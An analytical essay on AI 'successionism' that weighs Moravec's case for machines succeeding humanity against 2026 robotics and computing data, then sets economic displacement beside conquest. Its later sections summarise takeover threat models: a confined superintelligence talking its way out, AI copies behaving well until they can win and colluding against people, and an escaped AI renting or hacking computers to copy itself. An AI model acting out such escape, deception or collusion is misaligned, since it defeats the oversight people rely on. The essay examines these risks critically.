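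He suspected a further motive, which he called "uterine envy", men's envy of women's ability to bear children. Platt had asked Moravec whether his love of robots came from being unable to have biological children. Moravec, who had two stepchildren, replied that he had been obsessed with robots long before he became infertile. The motive does not affect whether machines would be good successors.

### How far does the comparison with parents hold?

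Unlike most children, who outlive their parents without causing their deaths, Moravec's machines would cause humanity's end. In *Robot* they bid up the price of the things people need to live, and in the future he described to Platt, machines that have evolved in space eventually want the Earth's materials for themselves. Moravec doubted that humanity would "last long" after that, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

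The comparison would fit much better if people freely stopped having children, lived out their lives in comfort and left the Earth to machines. Nobody would have been killed or impoverished. People could still disagree about whether human extinction would be bad, but nobody who wanted grandchildren would have to give them up.

Moravec hoped that machines would look after people for a time. In his preview of *Robot*, he wrote that people could probably arrange "a comfortable retirement before we fade away". He pointed out that some children can be persuaded to look after elderly parents, and thought people could likewise persuade "tame" machines to support them for a while. But neither kind of machine he described is much like a child, because the "wild" machines in space would have no duty to provide for anyone on Earth and the tame ones would be built to enjoy serving.

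He also told Platt that machines with enough computing power could trace the movements of atoms backwards and re-create everyone who had ever lived, so robots were much more likely than biological children to resurrect their parents. Penrose had already called this idea "a total misconception" in his review. He argued that no increase in computing power would make it possible, and that nobody could measure the present state of the world accurately enough to begin. Even if Penrose was wrong, people would have to rely on the machines wanting to bring them back.

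Most parents choose to have children, or at least accept the risk, but Platt asked Moravec about people who did not want his future. Moravec replied that they would "get used to it". He added that nobody would force it on them. They could choose whether to buy a housecleaning robot, then whether to upgrade to one that learned, and later to one that claimed to be conscious. Yet a little earlier he had compared progress to natural evolution, which is "inflicted on people", and individuals like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder.

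A series of voluntary purchases can produce a result that nobody chose. Suppose a robot saves its owner 1,000 dollars a year, but its use of land and energy raises everyone's living costs by a millionth of a dollar. Each person gains by buying one. If all 8 billion people do so, each saves 1,000 dollars and pays 8,000 more for necessities. Somebody who refuses to buy a robot has not consented to this result, but she is even worse off than the buyers because she pays the extra 8,000 and saves nothing.

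The robots might also influence the later purchases. Moravec expected his most advanced household robot to love its owner and therefore explain "why something that you want to do isn't what you should do", which would make its behavior more like that of the parent.

Moravec expected machines to inherit human goals because they would learn everything they knew from people. But a machine can learn what people value without valuing it. In his example, a third-generation robot handles an object carefully because its owner would be angry if it broke. The robot knows how the owner feels, but it takes care because its programming penalises it for upsetting people. If the penalty were removed or no owners were left, it would have no reason to be careful.

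Moravec had a better argument about the former humans among the Exes, because they would begin with human values. He expected them to stay decent and asked, "why choose to become a psychopath?" He also thought Exes would need a good reputation, but reputation matters only among those with something to trade, and people on Earth might have nothing that Exes wanted.

Hans Moravec told Charles Platt that the machines would at least be interested in humans as their ancestors, just as people are interested in the origins of life. Such interest would not guarantee human safety, since scientists also kill bacteria they study.

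Inheriting most human values might not be enough. In *Value Is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a mind that had nearly all human values but never got bored, and so repeated one ideal experience for ever. In *After Life*, Moravec had expected boredom to be among the first things uploaded people would reduce, so that they could concentrate on long problems. He did not suggest removing it altogether, but uploaded people might not know in advance how much they could safely remove.

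### The debate at Stanford

In April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter brought together Moravec, Bill Joy and the inventor Ray Kurzweil at Stanford University for a symposium called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Joy had just written in *Wired* that an uploaded person would probably not be human in any sense that people understand, and that "the robots would in no sense be our children".

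Kurzweil preferred to build intelligent machines by studying the brain and reproducing how it works. That approach better supports the family comparison, because a machine modelled closely on a human brain might have human motives from the start. Moravec's robots would begin by learning to find their way around a room and would acquire animal-like abilities one at a time. They would have only the motives that engineers and training gave them.

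Moravec thought that most of the apprehension about such machines came from a fear of change, since people knew how to live as they were but not what they would become. He quoted the Russian space pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who had written that humanity could not stay in its cradle for ever. Moravec's explanation may account for some people's unease, but it doesn't address Joy's reasons for expecting this particular change to be bad.

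He also argued that there was essentially no chance of stopping the technologies that worried Joy, because they could be developed on a small scale and a company that improved a process even slightly would grow at its competitors' expense. Even if he was right, people could still regret what they were unable to prevent. Moravec expected society to sort through the new possibilities partly by trial and error, and to develop defences against the dangers as living things had developed immune systems. But trial and error can't correct a mistake that ends humanity, because nobody would survive to learn from it.

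### Successionism in the 2020s

Critics now use "successionism" for the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. The view has spread beyond a few roboticists. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner for people who worked in AI. According to one guest, the host called them the last generation who would need to reproduce biologically, because they could upload their minds instead. This is one recollection of one dinner, but the host was repeating the promise Moravec made in the 1980s.

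Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error, is the best-known scientist to defend succession. In *AI Succession*, a talk he recorded for a 2023 conference in Shanghai, he quoted Moravec's passage about bowing out and argued that people should prepare for succession without fearing it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable. He said that humanity has no unified view or government that could decide how the world should be run, and that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level. Over time, he argued, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

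Like Moravec's argument, this leaves out how the machines would come to own anything. And even if succession were inevitable, it might still be bad. Sutton told Patel that people could choose to see AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to see them as alien and be horrified. But if this is a choice, being humanity's children can't be the reason to welcome the machines, because people would first need some other reason to see them as children.

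In *A Worthy Successor*, Dan Faggella, who founded the AI research company Emerj, defines a worthy successor as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He wants it to be conscious and able to keep creating new kinds of value. He opposes a race to build AI because he thinks it could easily produce an unworthy successor.

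Faggella's first condition directly addresses Penrose's fear of rulers that feel nothing, which Moravec had not done. But there is no agreed test for consciousness, and a machine trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. The conditions also don't require the successor to keep humans alive. Someone could agree that such a machine was more valuable than a person and still deny that it had a right to that person's land, just as a brilliant scientist has no right to a dull neighbour's house.

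In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, tries to explain why people find successionism attractive. He argues that people who build AI want to think of themselves as good but know that AI might end humanity. Believing that this would be a fine outcome relieves the conflict, so the belief spreads whether or not it is true. Similarly, Platt wondered in 1995 whether Moravec's wish to become more than human had come before his proof that it was a good idea. These suspicions don't refute the case for succession, but they are reasons to want it checked by people who don't build the machines.

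## How do the forecasts compare with what has happened by 2026?

Moravec urged people to make way for the machines and predicted when they would arrive. By late 2026, several of his dates had passed. Computers were slightly early in reaching the speed he thought a human mind required. Programs that use language and reason arrived years before he predicted, but robots that can do ordinary physical work are more than fifteen years late. No machine yet reproduces without a great deal of human help.

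### Four generations of robots

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec described four generations of universal robots, mass-produced machines that people could program for almost any physical task. He compared each successive generation to a more intelligent kind of animal and gave its computing power in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The table's last column gives the higher figures he adopted around 1999 in *Rise of the Robots*.

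| Generation | Dates | MIPS in 1993 | Comparable animal | Main ability | Revised MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Finds its way around and handles everyday objects | 5,000 |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learns on the job by trial and error | 100,000 |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Rehearses tasks in a simulation of its world | 5,000,000 |
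| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | Human | Reasons and understands language | 100,000,000 |

In Moravec's forecast, a first-generation robot that failed at a job in a cramped kitchen would keep failing until somebody changed its software. A second-generation robot would find its own solution after several false starts. A third-generation robot would practise in simulation first and probably succeed at its first real attempt. It could also learn by watching a person. The fourth generation matters most for the displacement argument, because Moravec expected these robots to accept an instruction as general as "make more robots" and work out how to do so.

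On this timetable, a robot on sale in 2026 should belong to the third generation. The 1999 revision raised the computing power but still had the first generation arriving by 2010 and human-level robots by 2040.

### How much computing does a brain do?

Moravec's estimates of brain power start from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had programmed computers to do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second, or 10 million detections a second. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that a computer needed about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching a retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

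Moravec changed his method of scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that in the mid-1980s he had compared numbers of neurons and arrived at 10 trillion operations a second for the brain, or 10 million MIPS, the figure in the text of the 1993 essay. He later compared volumes instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put the brain at about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS. He argued that evolution could as easily make two small neurons as one twice as large, so the amount of tissue should be a better guide to computing power than the number of cells.

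The neuron count was also less certain than it looked. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. That ratio of 1,000 would put the brain at 1 million MIPS. An estimate of 10 million MIPS would require a trillion neurons, which the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg gave as the top of the plausible range in a comment printed with Moravec's paper.

Moravec's 1993 table gives a human-class robot only 3 million MIPS, less than a third of the figure elsewhere in the same essay, and he did not explain why. The first three rows of the table rise about thirtyfold each decade, in line with his rule that computing improved a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, the fourth generation would have had about 30 million MIPS. A missing zero would explain the difference, but that is a guess.

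These disagreements change the dates relatively little. If computing speed grows a thousandfold every twenty years, it takes about three and a half years to go from 3 million to 10 million MIPS, and about ten years to go from 3 million to 100 million.

Sandberg also made his own estimate from the connections between groups of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It was 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's. Moravec replied that the result of a computation matters more than the number of signals it takes. He accepted that the retina, which has to be thin and transparent, was atypical. That constraint might have led evolution to pack an unusual amount of computing into it, which would make his estimate too high, or it might have made the retina less efficient, which would make the estimate too low.

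Moravec found some support in chess for his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played chess with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain power to chess. But he had no separate measure of that fraction, so if Deep Blue had needed only 300,000 MIPS, one part in 300 would have seemed just as plausible.

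### Computing power

Moravec repeatedly pushed back his forecasts for when brain-like computing would arrive. According to his 2004 history, he thought in 1974 that a programme on the scale of the Apollo Moon landings could reach a trillion operations a second in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he hoped for a supercomputer in about twenty. In the 1980s he predicted 10 trillion operations a second in a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s 100 trillion in a $1,000 personal computer by about 2030. The date slipped by more than forty years, although the last forecast was for a hundred times as much computing as the first, in a machine that an ordinary household could buy.

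That last forecast has held up well. In January 2025 the chip company Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5090, a $1,999 graphics card for home computers that can do about 105 trillion arithmetic operations a second. The comparison somewhat favors Moravec, because the card reaches that speed only on work that it can split into thousands of similar pieces, whereas he took his MIPS figures from tests of ordinary programs.

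Moravec was much too optimistic about memory. He observed that useful computers had always had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, and he thought the brain had the same ratio. A computer matching the brain would therefore need 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. The Nvidia card has 32 gigabytes, about a three-thousandth of that. He warned that a machine with too little memory for its speed could run only small programs, and the largest language models do not fit on a home computer.

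Moravec also underestimated how much companies would spend on a single AI system. In 1998 he saw no reason to use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available at low cost. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Companies have since spent far more than $20 million on training one system. Moravec's paper already contained the explanation. He noted that each animal has to learn for itself, while what a robot learns can be copied to others. If 10 million customers share the cost of a $20 million training run, each pays $2.

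In the same exchange, Hanson questioned whether computing power set the pace of AI research. If it did, he asked, why not dismiss most researchers and give supercomputers to the rest? Moravec responded with a model in which 1,000 researchers each cost $100,000 a year and used a computer that cost the same, while the price of computing halved every year. They would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with supercomputers, on the same total budget, would have it in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries, because many discoveries depend on luck and a large field has more chances to be lucky.

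He acknowledged that "Microsoft or someone else" might decide to give its researchers far more computing power, and thought this would speed up the work somewhat. This was a good guess, since from 2019 Microsoft paid for much of the computing that OpenAI used to build its language models.

Hanson's other objection was that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields limited by computing power, while other fields were limited by knowledge. Language models suggest that both men were partly right. The models needed an enormous amount of knowledge, as Hanson said, but engineers supplied it by using computing power to process human writing rather than entering facts by hand.

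### Language and reasoning came before hands

Moravec had noticed early that reasoning was easier to automate than physical work. In 1993 he pointed out that his university had built two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but that roboticists could offer only a complicated, unreliable machine for moving the pieces. He attributed this to evolution. Animals had been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought was perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people were not very good at it.

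He nevertheless expected machines to reach general intelligence from the bottom up, with perception and movement first, then learning, then a working model of the world, and reasoning last. Separate reasoning programs would keep improving in the meantime, but they could handle only small amounts of tidy information that people had prepared, until robots supplied them with a description of the real world.

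Moravec expected fourth-generation robots, which he dated to the 2030s, to understand language by simulating what they were told. If somebody told one that the water was running in the bathtub, its simulation would show the tub overflowing, and the robot would go and turn off the tap.

Engineers gave machines language by training models on text, without robot bodies, and the public began using these models in large numbers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Such a model can explain that a bath will overflow, but it can't physically turn off the tap. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both language and reasoning therefore arrived earlier than Moravec forecast, language by at least eight years.

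Moravec's 1998 image of machine progress has held up better than the timetable. He pictured human abilities as a landscape being flooded by rising computer power, with arithmetic and memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. Machines did become capable at mathematics before manual tasks, as the image implied. But Moravec placed social interaction as high as hand-eye coordination, and machines could hold a conversation well before they could tidy a kitchen.

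One likely reason is that people had already published vast amounts of text that machines could learn from, but nobody had a similar record of people working with their hands. Moravec's measure of computing power could not have revealed this obstacle.

Moravec had expected robots to replace farm and factory workers first, but machines' language and reasoning abilities advanced sooner. This changes the displacement argument, because machines now compete for desk work while people still do most of the mining, building and repair that machines would need in order to reproduce. The Olympiad result is evidence of capability, but it does not bring machines much closer to making more of themselves.

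### Robots at work

Moravec's best forecast about robots was the robot vacuum cleaner. In *Rise of the Robots*, he imagined a machine low enough to fit under furniture that would learn its way around a home and return to a dock to recharge and empty its dust. He thought it could open the first true mass market for robots. Companies now sell machines that closely fit this description. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, mostly for household use.

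He expected vacuum cleaners to lead to machines with arms and then, perhaps by 2010, to human-sized robots that could do almost any simple chore. This has not happened. Humanoid robots come closest in form, but the International Federation of Robotics describes most of their current uses as specialised, often with a person controlling the robot remotely. It also points out that safety rules for them remain unsettled, that they cost a lot to train and maintain, and that the financial case for buying them is still weak, above all for industrial users.

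Robots have spread much further in narrow jobs. Around 1999 Moravec counted only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots at work worldwide. Customers sent back machines that ran perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. He thought robots would have to work for six months without trouble before buyers accepted them. In 2025 suppliers sold 117,500 robots for transport and logistics alone.

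*Rise of the Robots* also contains a test of Moravec's main assumption. He wrote that if computing power was not enough, people would someday find skills that robots still lacked after their computers had matched a whole brain. In 2022 Nvidia released a computer for robots, the Jetson AGX Orin, that does about 5 trillion 32-bit calculations a second, equal to the 5 million MIPS that Moravec assigned to a robot with the mind of a monkey. Robots may now be failing an easier version of his test, which is to match the skills of a monkey that can climb a tree and peel a fruit without anyone steering it.

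In 1998 the Polish computer scientist Włodzisław Duch argued that speed was necessary but that a machine also needed the right structure. He recalled that Japan's "fifth generation" project had measured its computers by logical steps per second, and that not much had come of it. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse, whose brain is a thousand times smaller than a person's, could achieve human intelligence. That is a good argument that size matters, but it does not show that size is sufficient.

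Robot learning has followed the path Moravec described, but later than he predicted. He expected factory computers to train robots in simulation by about 2010, using data that real robots had gathered about everyday objects. He thought collecting this data would take a large effort supervised by people. Engineers now train robots to walk in simulation and copy the result to each machine, but the data collection is still under way. In The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026), Susanne Bieller, secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics, said that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work. Research institutions had bought them, or companies were using them to generate data for AI models.

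### How many robots are there?

Displacement depends more on the growth of the robot population than on the skill of any one robot. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year before. That is one robot for every 1,640 people. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots that year, but the stock rose by only about 400,000, so roughly a third of the new robots replaced old ones.

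At 9 per cent a year, the stock of robots doubles about every eight years and would take some 86 years to match the human population. The machines in the earlier example, which copied themselves once a year, would take 33 years. The International Federation of Robotics expects annual installations to grow from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7 per cent a year.

Robots are also not spreading as a self-reproducing population would. Such a population grows fastest where it already has many members, unless it runs short of something it needs. Growth in robot numbers depends instead on companies' orders. In 2025, installations fell by 19 per cent in Japan, which has one of the world's largest robot populations, and by 8 per cent in Germany, by far the largest market in Europe. Installations in China rose by 20 per cent, to 354,000, and made up 59 per cent of the world total.

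Counts of humanoid robots vary widely. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 sales in 2025 of humanoids taller than 140 centimetres. Its service-robot figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers and are not scaled up to the whole industry. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) cites a figure of 14,400 for Chinese manufacturers, about 80% of global shipments, which implies about 18,000 worldwide. Part of the gap is probably due to definitions, since the federation excludes shorter robots and those made for consumers or armies.

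Numbers for 2026 are higher but come largely from companies with a commercial interest. AgiBot, a Chinese manufacturer, told Global Times that it shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of the year and had 43.1 per cent of the market. If both figures are right, the whole industry shipped about 22,500 in six months, more than in all of 2025 by the newspaper's figures. Bank of America expects shipments of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million a year by 2030, which would still be less than a hundredth of the number of babies born each year.

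Sales on this scale would not show that humanoids were replacing workers. Bieller told Reuters that carmakers, among the first to try humanoids, had only single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of them in their plants. Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026), a Chinese report on the robot maker Unitree's first published results since its shares began trading, says the robots are used mainly for commercial shows and scientific research, and not on a large scale in production.

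Moravec thought that second-generation robots, which he dated to the 2010s, might become the largest industry on Earth. The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector* reports that Unitree, one of the world's biggest makers of humanoid and four-legged robots, disclosed revenue of 665 million yuan, or roughly 100 million dollars, for the third quarter of 2026. Its profit fell, partly because it spent three and a half times as much on research as a year earlier. According to The Standard, Chinese regulators are asking how much of the industry's revenue comes from real commercial demand rather than state-backed projects.

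The number of robots alone can overstate how close machines are to displacing humanity. Sales of consumer robots rose by 37 per cent in 2025. If that growth continued, annual sales would exceed annual human births by about 2030. But nearly all of these robots would be household appliances, which could grow in number, as cattle have, without controlling anything.

### Do robots build robots?

Moravec also wrote that by 2025 a factory's supercomputer would work out from a robot's design the sequence of actions by which other robots could assemble it. Robots do help to make robots; the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc, for example, has long used its own machines in its factories. But engineers plan the production line, technicians repair it, and outside suppliers provide the chips, motors and metals.

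AgiBot has made 20,000 humanoid robots, and its own account shows that much of the work lies outside the robots themselves. It told Global Times that mass production requires supply chains, quality control, delivery networks and long-term maintenance, and it called each a separate challenge from building a prototype. AgiBot would have reason to advertise robots that make themselves, but it described the organisation it had to build instead.

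Laboratory machines have come closer to copying themselves, but only when people supplied much of what they needed. In 2005 Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University demonstrated a small stack of motorised cubes that could assemble a second stack like itself in a few minutes. People had made the cubes and put them where the machine could pick them up, much like the spare parts in von Neumann's first scheme. In 2008 Adrian Bowyer's project at the University of Bath produced RepRap, a 3D printer that printed many of the plastic parts for another printer. People bought the motors, electronics and metal rods, and assembled the machine by hand.

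Neither machine made its own "vitamin parts", such as microchips. The cubes assembled copies of themselves from ready-made parts, and the printer made some of its own parts but could not assemble them.

### Copying software

A computer program can easily make a complete copy of itself, because the computer already has all the machinery for copying. This is closer to what Moravec described in 1998, when he wrote that each customer's copy of a trained program was "born" fully educated. Starting a new copy of a program that can do office work takes minutes if a computer is free to run it.

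The number of available computers limits how far software can copy itself. Suppose a program copies itself once a minute, every copy does the same, and a million computers are available. The program fills them all in about twenty minutes. After that, its population can grow only as fast as people build more computers, which requires mines, chip factories and power stations. Self-copying software can therefore spread as fast as the displacement argument requires, but it lacks closure because it can't make the hardware it runs on.

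Unlike a count of robots, a count of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) therefore shows how much computing power a laboratory has chosen to use. The laboratory can start a thousand agents in the morning and stop them in the evening without making or destroying a machine. The count would be evidence of reproduction only if the agents obtained computers for themselves and kept running when their owners wanted them to stop. Even the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on hardware that people had built and powered.

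Copies of software could still affect wages long before machines can make all their own parts, because wages fall in Hanson's growth model whether people or machines build the computers.

### What the robot figures imply for jobs

A rough calculation suggests that robots cannot yet have replaced many of the world's workers. The number of industrial robots in use rose by about 400,000 in 2025. If each additional robot did the work of three people by working around the clock, they would replace 1.2 million workers, or about one in 3,000 of the roughly 3.6 billion people with jobs. The 7,000 full-size humanoids would replace at most 21,000 more, and many of these robots were not doing productive work.

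The true effect could be smaller still, because some of these robots do jobs that employers can't fill. The International Federation of Robotics lists labour shortages and demographic change among the reasons for demand. A robot that fills a vacant job displaces nobody, although it may let the employer avoid offering higher pay. The effect could also be much larger than the world average in some places, since most new robots go to a few countries and to particular industries such as carmaking.

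In 1993 Moravec expected each step in automation to displace one group of workers and create a smaller number of jobs of another kind. If many people had the skills for the new jobs, competition would hold down pay. If few did, they would earn a lot and work long hours while others had no work. Both results could be missed in average employment figures, so a fair test would compare workers whose jobs machines can do with similar workers whose jobs machines can't do.

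That comparison matters most for office work, because software can take over a desk job without adding a robot to the federation's totals. But a fall in desk jobs would show only that machines can replace some workers, not that machines had begun to keep the income from their work. In 2026, the money from robots still goes to companies such as Unitree, which have human shareholders and customers.

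## How does displacement differ from conquest?

The main difference is that the machines or their owners buy what humans have in the displacement argument, while the machines take it in the conquest argument. Many writers who warned about intelligent machines in the 1990s and later mixed the two arguments, even though the two depend on different assumptions about the machines and the people around them.

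### What each argument requires

| Requirement | Displacement | Conquest |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile intent | No | No, but the machines must be willing to use force or deceit |
| Coordination among machines | No, since competition between them is what raises prices | Yes if there are many machines, no if there is only one |
| Superhuman ability | No, if machines cost less than people | Yes, if there are few machines |
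| Large numbers | Yes | No, if one machine is capable enough |
| Legal standing | Machines, their companies or their owners must be able to hold property | No |
| Human consent | People agree to each sale or purchase, though not to the overall result | No |

Displacement can happen even when every machine obeys its owner. Suppose ten people each own a robot company and order its machines to expand as fast as the law allows. The companies bid up the price of farmland until a landless worker can no longer afford food. Better control over the machines would not help the worker, because the owners already control them.

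A single machine could conquer a country without having an economy of its own. If a program gained control of the country's missiles and the government obeyed it for fear of them being fired, the program would have taken power, even though it owned nothing and could not build another machine. It would still need people to run the power stations and replace its chips, so it could not kill everyone without destroying itself. To outlive humanity, a machine would need complete closure, meaning the ability to do all such work without people, however it came to power.

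### Drifting into dependence

People might also lose control without anyone outbidding or attacking them. Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician whose bombs killed three people over 17 years, described this possibility in a passage that Ray Kurzweil reprinted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Joy read it there before learning who had written it. One of the bombs had badly injured a friend of Joy's, and Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning and reprinted the passage in his *Wired* article.

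Kaczynski supposed that machines could do everything better than people. In that case, he expected people to let machines make more decisions because the results were better, until the decisions that kept society running were too complex for humans to make. Switching the machines off would then "amount to suicide". He did not expect humans to hand over power on purpose, or machines to seize it.

Displacement requires capable machines and human consent to each step, but the machines don't have to be hostile, exist in large numbers or own property. The result resembles the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people lose influence but don't necessarily become poor.

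However, depending on machines in general is different from depending on any particular machine. A city that cannot live without electricity can still change its supplier. People could keep some control if they could replace one system at a time and judge whether its successor was better. Kaczynski's conclusion therefore holds only if people have lost the ability to judge results as well as to make the decisions.

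He also considered what would happen if humans kept control of the machines. A small elite would run the large systems and no longer need anybody else's work. If it was ruthless, it might exterminate everyone else. A more humane elite might use propaganda to lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity died out, or keep people comfortable and occupied with hobbies, like domestic animals. The machines obey their owners in all of these futures, so their obedience does not guarantee a peaceful outcome.

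### Vinge and Warwick on superior intelligence

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, put much more weight on the machines' ability. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast is still open. He cited Moravec's estimate of when computers would match the brain, but not Moravec's argument about markets. He saw technological unemployment as a sign that the change was approaching. Without superhuman minds, he thought, better technology would bring only "a glut of technical riches".

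Vinge doubted that anyone could keep such a mind confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. The prisoner could spend ten years working out "helpful advice" that would lead to freedom, while only about five minutes passed outside. The example involves a single machine with no money. It assumes that thinking is enough to escape, but a prisoner who knew little about the masters might not be able to work out what they would believe.

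He thought built-in rules would fail for a different reason. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competing companies or countries would favour machines without them. This competition leads towards conquest because the rivals keep choosing the machines that would be hardest to control, even if no machine ever outbids a person for food.

Vinge called human extinction "one possibility" and thought others might be worse. He asked readers to consider how people treat animals. He also imagined that a superhuman mind might use minds of roughly human ability as components, and that these might be the closest thing to humans left. Some might be so single-minded that people in his time would have put them in a mental hospital.

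Kevin Warwick was much more definite about the outcome. In *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), an article published with his book *March of the Machines*, he argued that humans dominate other species only because they are more intelligent, and that machines more intelligent than humans would dominate them. He expected humans to live "a life of slavery", kept on farms and perhaps as pets.

One of Warwick's examples counts against the idea that intelligence is enough. He imagined a person born with a thousand times the normal brain power, and thought that others could probably drown this superhuman in the Thames and sleep soundly. In his account, machines are protected because people depend on them. Networks might begin by running banks and the stock exchange and then take charge of a country's missiles and pilotless aircraft. An intelligent defence system might fire first if it predicted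 that the enemy's system would do the same. Neither side would dare to switch off its own system, because that would leave the country exposed.

Warwick expected conquest to begin when governments that feared one another gave weapons to machines, and he thought this rivalry would put the machines in command. De Garis expected human rivalry to cause a war over whether to build the machines at all.

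The Independent reported that Warwick expected a machine to match some human thinking within fifty years and thought a takeover might begin by the end of the following century. Warwick gave an earlier date in *In the Mind of the Machine* (1998). In a passage that Jim Fehlinger (1999) quoted on a mailing list, Warwick described a world in 2050 where machines keep many humans as general labourers because people can understand simple orders.

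Machines would have reason to keep human slaves only while the slaves' work was worth more than the cost of feeding them. If machines can build robots that do the same work more cheaply, human slaves become uneconomic, as farm horses did after the tractor. Warwick's scenario of human labourers therefore makes most sense in a period when machines hold power but cannot yet reproduce without human labour.

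### Joy's warning about self-replication

Joy's own warning included machines that need neither intelligence nor money. He grouped robots with engineered organisms and nanobots (microscopic robots) because all might copy themselves. He wrote that a bomb explodes only once, but one self-copying machine can become many.

He quoted Eric Drexler, an engineer who popularised the idea of building things molecule by molecule. Drexler imagined artificial "plants" whose leaves were no more efficient than ordinary solar cells but which still crowded out real plants and covered the Earth with inedible foliage. This would be a very simple form of displacement, because the plants would have no owners, customers or plans, and nobody would have to sell them anything. Drexler added that such replicators might be superior in an evolutionary sense without being valuable. The same could be true of Moravec's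 robots, since winning a competition for resources would not make them worthy successors.

Joy also feared that people would deliberately release replicators as weapons. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, but he thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, so small groups or even individuals could use them.

Joy underestimated how hard it is to build a machine that copies itself. He wrote that once an intelligent robot existed, it would be "only a small step" to a robot species, but the problem of closure suggests that this step is very large. He also thought the breakthrough that would make Drexler's molecular "assemblers" possible was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody had built a general-purpose assembler by 2026. His warning applies better to engineered organisms. An engineer who modifies a bacterium starts with closure, because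 the bacterium can already make all its own parts from materials around it.

### Large numbers and a planned attack

Large numbers could also help machines conquer humanity. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, assumed that AI systems would work together to overthrow humanity and asked whether they could win. He thought they could, even if none was more capable than a skilled person.

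His reason was that training an AI takes far more computing than running one. He supposed that training the first human-level system took 10³⁰ operations and that running a copy took 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could then run copies for a total of

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. That is enough to run roughly 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6 per cent of the 5 billion people of working age. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, so their number might soon reach billions. The starting figure depends heavily on the cost of running a copy. If it were ten times as high, there would be about 30 million.

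Karnofsky expected humans to do most of the work of multiplying these systems, because using them would be profitable. The AIs would mostly behave well while their numbers grew, and attack only when they had a real chance of winning. Until then, the conquest he described could look exactly like displacement. Counting the AI systems or adding up their earnings would not show which was under way.

Displacement and conquest differ in whether the machines cooperate with each other. Karnofsky considered the objection that AIs owned by different companies and governments would keep each other in check. He replied that if the AIs sided with each other against people, the relevant comparison would be between the total strength of AIs and that of humans. In Moravec's market, by contrast, the machines serve rival companies and bid against each other.

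Karnofsky assumed this cooperation to examine its consequences, and left the reasons for it to later essays. Copies of a single system might cooperate easily because they would probably have the same goals. But they would also tend to behave alike in tests, so catching one in a plot might expose the rest.

He thought that limiting the number of AIs might not be enough to prevent an attack. If most of the world's computers were free for other uses, a single AI that escaped control could try to rent or break into them and copy itself. He took this point from the researcher Carl Shulman, who compared the unused computers to dry tinder.

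### Taking resources instead of buying them

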